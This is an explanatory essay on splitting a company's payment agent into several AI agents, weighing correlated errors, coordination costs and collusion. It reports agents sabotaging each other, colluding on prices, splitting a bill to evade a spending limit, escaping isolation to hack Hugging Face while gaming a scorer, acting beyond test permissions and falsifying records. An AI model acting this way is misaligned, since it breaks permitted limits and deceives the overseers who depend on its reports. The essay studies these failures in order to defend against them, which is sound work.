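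Least privilege deliberately limits each agent to the information its own task requires, so warning signs can be split between agents. The records agent may have data showing that a supplier changed banks last week, while the invoice agent may have a bill from that supplier for three times the usual amount. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they are reason to stop the payment. Neither agent can connect them unless one shares its information with the other.

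Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others and then reversed the lockout.

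The agents could fight this way because they had administrator rights on the shared server. Narrow permissions would have blocked the worst of it. The company also doesn't always want agents to settle a conflict themselves. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. If the company told the payment agent to avoid late fees and the invoice agent to hold doubtful bills, it might prefer to decide which instruction takes priority.

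### What coordination costs

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses by working with a copy of itself. They gave the model a complete puzzle, then gave two copies half the facts each and let them talk. The tax is the single model's score minus the pair's score. Across 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, the weakest models lost about half their accuracy, and stronger models lost less.

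The failures came mostly from poor communication between the agents. Agents stated things that appeared in neither half, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, didn't put the two halves together, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions addressing all four habits recovered much of the loss, but not all of it.

If the agents all have the same facts, a team has to beat the simpler alternative of asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of those, the team did no better than repeated attempts. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with an average of 67.0% for a single attempt, but a vote among five answers with no debate was right 74.7% of the time.

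Discussion can make accurate agents worse. Suppose one round corrects 30% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right answers wrong. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, discussion then helps agents whose starting accuracy is below 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and hurts those above it. Agents that start at 60% improve to 66%, while agents at 90% fall to 84%. An invoice agent that is usually right may therefore gain little from another agent's opinion. It would gain more from a fact it lacks, such as the warehouse's record of a delivery.

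Conversation also uses tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that suppliers charge for. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the discussion uses as many tokens as this number of separate attempts by one agent:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is one half, three agents talking for two rounds use as many tokens as nine separate attempts, and six agents use as many as 27, so doubling the team triples the token use. In practice, some of the reading is wasted. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) cites measurements of five-agent code review teams in which 29% to 38% of the tokens were context that the receiving agents never acted on.

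Splitting the work doesn't always require more resources, though. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small agents could match much larger single models. A team running on a model with 8 billion parameters took 7.9 seconds per question, while the same model working alone took 21.8 seconds and a model four times its size took 32.9. The team was faster partly because each helper read only a short prompt, which is also an advantage of narrow roles. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams when both were allowed the same amount of thinking. But it also gives a theoretical reason to expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the information it is given.

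Teams also do well when the pieces of a job don't depend on each other, as in checking a thousand unrelated invoices rather than deciding whether to pay an unusual one. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code, and in the areas that both searched, it found a similar number of flaws per token. It also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

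### Agents that would wait alone but not together

Splitting an agent can also affect whether the parts are corrigible, meaning that they let people oversee them and switch them off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) introduced a model in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would help, and trusts the person to judge correctly, it never does worse by waiting. If the person sometimes errs, a confident enough agent prefers to act without waiting.

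Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how confident that is. Suppose the agent expects its action to be worth *μ*, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and let *β* measure how erratic the person is. If the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it waits as long as:

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

In the two-agent version, a company has two possible advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own agent. A marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent overrides the manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's result plus 60% of the second's. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below that, either agent would wait if the other were switched off. The table shows what each agent expects when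 both are on, with the first agent's figure first.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second agent waits for permission, the first does slightly better by launching without it (0.41 against 0.39). Once the first launches, the second does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable result is that both launch without permission, although both expect to do better if both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to be a mistake.

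Agrawal and colleagues prove that two agents that would each wait for approval alone will also wait when working together, if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. Even a small interaction between the actions can break this result. For example, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth 0.4, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, the action is worth 0.55 when the other agent also acts, and the agent no longer waits. A shared spending limit could create similar pressure in the payments office, because an agent that waits for approval may find that another has used up the week's allowance.

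The result is mathematical, and nobody has shown that language models reason this way. The agents in the mathematical model choose at the same moment and can't talk to each other. In the advertising example, each agent only slightly preferred waiting to begin with, by 0.49 to 0.48. But the example suggests enforcing the manager's approval with software that the agents can't override, which for the payments company is at the bank. The agents can then only wait or switch themselves off, and with the same figures both prefer to wait.

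### Three agents in the payments office

Compared with one agent that has all five actions, three separate agents would change the company's risks roughly as follows:

| What goes wrong | One agent | Three agents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals one login | The thief gets all five actions | The thief gets one or two | Lower |
| An agent enters the wrong amount | It may pay the bill and reconcile its own mistake | The payment agent may notice, if it sees the original order | Lower |
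| A forged email announces new bank details | The agent changes the account and pays | The records agent changes the account, and the payment agent pays what is on record | Little change |
| A decision needs facts from several steps | The agent has all of them | An agent may not pass on what it knows | Higher |
| The company changes a rule | It edits one set of instructions | It edits three, and may miss one | Higher |
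| Two goals conflict | One agent has to weigh them | Two agents may undo each other's work | Higher |

The third row is disappointing because forged bank details were the main reason for worrying about the agent. If the payment agent pays whatever is due to whatever account is on record, anyone who fools the records agent can still cause a false payment, even though two agents are now involved. To lower this risk, the payment agent or the policy gate has to check something that the records agent didn't supply, such as a confirmation by phone.

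Splitting the work can also leave a responsibility that no agent holds. Suppose the company cancels a cleaning contract in October, and in November the cleaners send their usual bill for $1,900. The records agent received the cancellation, but its job is to maintain names and account numbers, and those haven't changed. The invoice agent sees a bill that matches the previous ones and enters it. The payment agent sees an invoice that is due, within its limit and from a genuine supplier, so it pays. Every agent did its job correctly, but the company still paid for cleaning it had canceled. The original agent read all the mail and might have connected the bill to the cancellation.

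Afterwards, it would be hard to say which agent was at fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this as an open research question for both fixing and governing systems. The company can assign responsibility in advance without waiting for an answer. It could make the head of finance answerable for whether the company owes each bill, and have the policy gate refuse any invoice without a current order or contract. It could also let any of the three agents put a payment on hold until a person releases it, whereas objectors in Shen and colleagues' consultancy could only send emails that the others were free to ignore.

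The company should also test the three agents together before it relies on them, because testing each one alone would not have caught the problem with the cleaners' bill. The tests should include canceled contracts, disputed bills and forged letters, with each agent seeing only some of the warning signs.

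## Whether separated agents act independently

The payments company's three agents protect it only if they don't tend to fail together. When the invoice agent accepts a forged bill, the payment agent has to be reasonably likely to reject it. Separate names, logins and permissions don't guarantee this. Two agents can act as one in at least four ways:

| Kind of failure | What it looks like in the payments office | Do the agents exchange messages about it? |
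|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Two agents both read a refund as a bill | No |
| Tacit coordination | One agent enters a large bill in parts that stay below the payment limit, and another pays the parts | No |
| Explicit collusion | The two agents agree to do this and not to mention it | Yes |
| Capture by an outsider | One forger fools or takes over both agents | Not necessarily |

A remedy for one reason that separated agents fail to act independently may do nothing for another. For example, reading the agents' messages can expose explicit collusion, but it won't catch two agents that misread the same invoice without communicating.

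### When both agents make the same mistake

Suppose the invoice agent misreads 2% of invoices. The company adds a second agent to check its work, which reads the same invoices and misreads 10% of them. When the two readings differ, a person looks at the invoice. When both agents misread it in the same way, the company pays the wrong amount.

If *p* is the invoice agent's error rate, *q* is the checker's, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both fail on the same invoice is:

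*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the chance that both agents fail by coincidence. The second adds the failures that have a common cause. The correlation is 0 if one agent's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, and it rises the more often they fail on the same invoices. With these error rates the square root is 0.042, so a correlation of 0.05 is enough to make the second term larger than the first, which is 0.002.

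| Correlation | Both agents fail | Wrong payments per 10,000 invoices | Share of the invoice agent's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 20 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.62% | 62 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1.04% | 104 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 1.46% | 146 | 27% |
| About 0.43 | 2.00% | 200 | 0% |

In the last row, the checker misreads every invoice that the invoice agent misreads, so the correlation is as high as these error rates allow. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the correlation, because the invoice agent's error rate is 2% and the checker's is 10% in every row.

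The calculation assumes that two wrong readings always match. If the agents misread an invoice differently, a person would notice the disagreement. But models seem to differ in their mistakes less often than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options. But a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

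### How different the models are

One remedy is to run the checker on another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this some support, since it found that models from the same developer share more errors. It also found that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones, so the remedy may help less when both agents use accurate models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families make independent errors. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

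Kohli converts the average correlation *r* among *n* judges into an effective number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven.

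Most of those models are now old, and people often disagree about the sentences in that test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. (A correlation that high is possible because the three have similar error rates.)

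In the same test, two leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. A leading model's supplier was therefore a poor guide to how independent it would be. Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07.

A weaker checker can therefore stop more wrong payments than a stronger one. Suppose the payments company chooses between a strong checker that misreads 5% of invoices, with errors that have a correlation of 0.42 with the invoice agent's, and a weak one that misreads 30%, with a correlation of 0.07. The strong checker lets through about 138 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices and the weak one about 105. But the weak checker disagrees with the invoice agent much more often, so it would send about 30% of all invoices to a person, probably too many to read carefully, compared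 with 4% for the strong one. The error rates are invented and the correlations come from judging chatbots, so the company would have to measure its own.

The checker's independence also depends on when it sees the invoice agent's answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model more readily adopts another system's wrong answer when that answer resembles the model's own errors. A checker that starts from the invoice agent's entry may therefore accept a mistake that it would have been only somewhat likely to make alone. The company can have the checker read the invoice and record an amount before it sees the entry. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that agents that vote in a group answer before they see each other's answers.

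Agents on different models can still share a false belief if they trust the same records. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. While four of them were organizing an event, one running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, running on Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. The agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A false entry in the supplier records could mislead all three of the payments company's agents in the same way.

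### Coordination without messages

Agents that run on the same model can also make the same choice when that choice isn't an error. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Almost none of the agents could work because the whole group did this, whereas one agent doing it would have been a nuisance.

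Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and run on different models. The payments company's agents have different jobs, but they share an employer, a ledger and perhaps a model, so they may well respond similarly to an unusual event such as a price scare.

Similar behavior can turn into coordination when agents watch each other. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One explained that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board that listed them.

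Anthropic counts this as collusion. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed fiercely. The test is whether the price stays above the competitive level. But the experiment does show that agents can follow each other closely using public information, so closing the private channels isn't enough to make them independent.

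The payments company's agents could use the ledger as that public board. Suppose a genuine invoice for $18,000 is waiting for someone to raise the $5,000 limit. The invoice agent enters it as four bills of $4,500, and the payment agent, which sees four valid bills within its limit, pays them that day. If both agents have instructions to avoid late fees, the invoice agent has found a method that works and will probably use it again. A search of their messages would find no proposal to break the limit, because neither agent made one.

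### Private channels and collusion

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion inside teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies between hospital departments. Every result earned a known number of points, so the researchers could calculate how many fewer points each agent got from its choice than it would have from its best alternative.

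In the main experiment, two randomly chosen members of each team had a private channel and no hint that they should collude. The researchers compared each team with an identical one that had no private channel, using two measures. The first, the pair's advantage, shows whether those two agents gave up less than their colleagues did. For the second, a language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

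Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating of the messages by 0.51 on average, well beyond chance, but it didn't reliably raise the pair's advantage. The pair gained with 11 of the 19 models, and luck alone would produce a gain in about half of them. When the researchers told the pairs to maximize their joint reward, the pairs gained with 15 of the 19. Nakamura and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, many more times and found a real advantage for the pair without that instruction, but they chose that model because it had already shown a large effect.

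These results are mildly reassuring because agents with a private channel talked in ways that looked collusive more often than they acted on that talk. Some of the talk was also close to ordinary teamwork, such as agreeing not to take the same task. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Most of the teams ran on copies of one model, so it provides little evidence about teams that mix models.

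When the researchers did tell the agents to collude, their success depended heavily on their positions. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. In the payments office, the corresponding pair is the records agent and the payment agent, which together can send money to a new account. The company should watch their contact most closely. Nakamura and colleagues tested two defenses, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against other evidence, and both significantly reduced collusion.

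### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents cooperated on a far larger scale during an OpenAI test of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned a shared internal service into a message board and got onto the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

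Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents on the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

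Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They divided up the work, and while it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the others information.

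This was explicit collusion, but the other kinds of failure contributed to it. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model. They also shared the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around that check.

Agents could also compromise each other's independent judgment. One agent stopped when it recognized that it had no permission to run code on a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and continued.

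OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and left, and others that objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. But they were a small minority. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work in teams. If so, a company that wants an independent checker has a problem that permissions can't fix, because developers have good commercial reasons to train models to cooperate. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

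The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with directions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. AISI had not given agents in different runs a way to communicate, but they could all reach the same public website.

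Both organizations had relaxed their safeguards for these tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from one of its ordinary products could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume. The incidents show that agents can find one another through systems nobody thought of as channels, but because the safeguards were relaxed, they therefore don't show how often a company's office agents would behave as these did.

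### Collusion and redundancy among people

Companies have long had to worry that a supervisor and a worker will protect each other. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker wants to hide, and can suppress that proof but can't forge it. If the truth would cost the worker $1,000, the worker will offer up to $1,000 for silence, in money or in favors. The owner then has to make reporting the proof worth at least as much to the supervisor, or reduce what the worker would lose. The supervisor is still useful, but less so than if the two could not make a deal.

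AI agents can trade favors, even though they have no use for a bribe. In July 2026, some offered their expertise on the message board in return for help. The company can't rely on a bonus to keep a checker honest, so it should look at what each agent's instructions reward. If the invoice agent and its checker share a target of zero overdue bills, letting a doubtful bill through helps both meet it. The company could instead judge the checker by how many planted bad invoices it catches and how many good ones it wrongly holds.

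Separation of duties forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, but some find one, and the losses are then typically larger. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report on fraud by employees put the median loss at $75,000 for one person acting alone, $135,000 for two people, and $329,000 for three or more. These figures show that a rule requiring two people doesn't always prevent fraud. They don't prove that accomplices cause the larger losses, because they cover only frauds that somebody discovered, and a large fraud may need more people.

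A person looking for an accomplice also risks exposure. But the agents on OpenAI's message board recruited hundreds of others in a few days, despite refusals. A second agent is therefore likely to protect a company less than a second employee would, unless the company has made that agent hard to reach.

Adding more checkers can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan identifies three dangers in proposals to protect nuclear facilities with more guards. Some failures affect every guard at once or come from the guards themselves. Guards may put in less effort when they know that others are on duty. And managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

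The payments company could face all of these. Suppose one forged email in a hundred fools every agent running on a particular model, and two agents on that model otherwise fail independently, at rates of 2% and 10%. A forged email then gets past both about 1.2% of the time. Adding a third agent on the same model, also with a 10% failure rate, would lower this only to about 1.02%, and adding more could not bring it below 1%.

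An extra agent can also cause harm itself. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a thief, a team of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including at least one. Adding a checker that can change accounts or release money raises the risk in the same way, but a checker that can only hold a payment adds much less risk. Agents may also put in less effort when they expect a colleague to catch mistakes, as reviewers in the AI Organizations study seemed to do.

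Managers are likely to take greater risks because the extra check seems to justify relaxing another limit. Suppose the company adds the 10% checker and then raises the payment limit from $5,000 to $20,000. With a correlation of 0.3, the checker prevents 27% of wrong payments. But if the size of wrong payments rises in line with the limit, each is four times as large, and the company loses nearly three times as much as it did with no checker.

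### Whether splitting hides coordination or exposes it

Splitting an agent can make an organization look safer than it is. If two copies of one model approve a payment, an auditor may count two decisions and AuthorityLens would count two principals, whereas before the split everyone at least knew that one agent was responsible.

But splitting authority also creates evidence. A single agent that decides to falsify the accounts may never reveal the plan outside its own reasoning, whereas two agents that each hold part of the authority have to communicate, and the company can record what they send. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct who had assigned what to whom in July largely because the agents had written it down. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

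That monitoring wasn't running during the tests, and it would have helped only if someone had acted on what it found. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Repairs after that incident happened to erase the board, but the agents had built another by July 8.

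The agents also sent about 14,000 messages and files a day, far more than people could read. The investigators had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Anderson argues that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

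Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases they found were small tests. The payments company should therefore take its evidence from the bank and the accounting system, and store it where the agents don't have write access.

On balance, splitting authority among agents exposes coordination when the company controls the channels and someone reads the messages. It is more likely to hide coordination when the agents can write freely to shared folders, ticket comments and websites. It exposes very little tacit coordination, which appears in payment patterns rather than in messages.

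### What makes a split real

Giving the checker different information probably reduces shared errors more than giving it a different model. Suppose one checker rereads each invoice, while another compares it with the warehouse's count of the goods. Both fail 10% of the time. The first checker's failures have a correlation of 0.3 with the invoice agent's mistakes, so it lets through 146 wrong payments per 10,000 invoices. The warehouse makes mistakes for other reasons, such as miscounting boxes. If these are unrelated to the invoice agent's mistakes, the second checker lets through only 20 wrong payments.

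A policy gate helps for a similar reason, because it never reads the email that fooled the agents. But it relies on the company's records, so it should also require something the agents can't produce, such as an entry by the clerk who phoned the supplier. As in Jing's experiment, the agents must not be able to change the gate's rules.

Different models are still useful, particularly against an attack written for one of them, but the company should choose a pair by measuring their errors.

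The company should also limit how agents can reach each other. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text between agents with fixed forms. If the invoice agent can send the payment agent only a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date, it can do little to persuade the payment agent or pass on a forged instruction. The form should still let an agent put a payment on hold and tell a person why. The company should then list every other place where one agent can write and another can read. A payment agent doesn't need the open internet, and cutting off its access removes meeting places like the one AISI's agents used.

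Finally, the company has to test the agents as a group. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with known answers to find out which mistakes the models share. If the payments company tested 1,000 invoices with known answers, its invoice agent would misread about 20. An independent checker would also misread about 2 of those 20, while a checker whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the invoice agent's would misread about 15. A test of that size can distinguish a good checker from a nearly useless one, but not a correlation of 0.20 from one of 0.25.

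Shared errors are the easiest of the four failures to test for, but the company can test for the other three as well. To detect explicit collusion, it can run the same invoices with the channels between the agents open and then closed, much as Nakamura and colleagues did, and see whether the payments change. To detect capture, it can send one forged letter to every address the agents read and count how many agents act on it. To detect tacit coordination, it can check whether bills just under $5,000 have become more common since it introduced the limit. It should repeat these tests whenever a supplier updates a model, because an update can change which mistakes the agents share.

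Passing such tests doesn't prove that the agents act independently. The agents at OpenAI formed their collective over several days, during a test with tens of thousands of agents and many impossible tasks. An afternoon test with 1,000 invoices would not reproduce those conditions. The payments office has three agents and mostly solvable tasks, so the risk there should be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

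If the company can't show that two agents fail independently, it should treat them as one. They should share one spending limit, and neither's approval should count as a check on the other. The company can still keep them apart for convenience, or to limit what a stolen login can do, without claiming that a second party has reviewed a payment.
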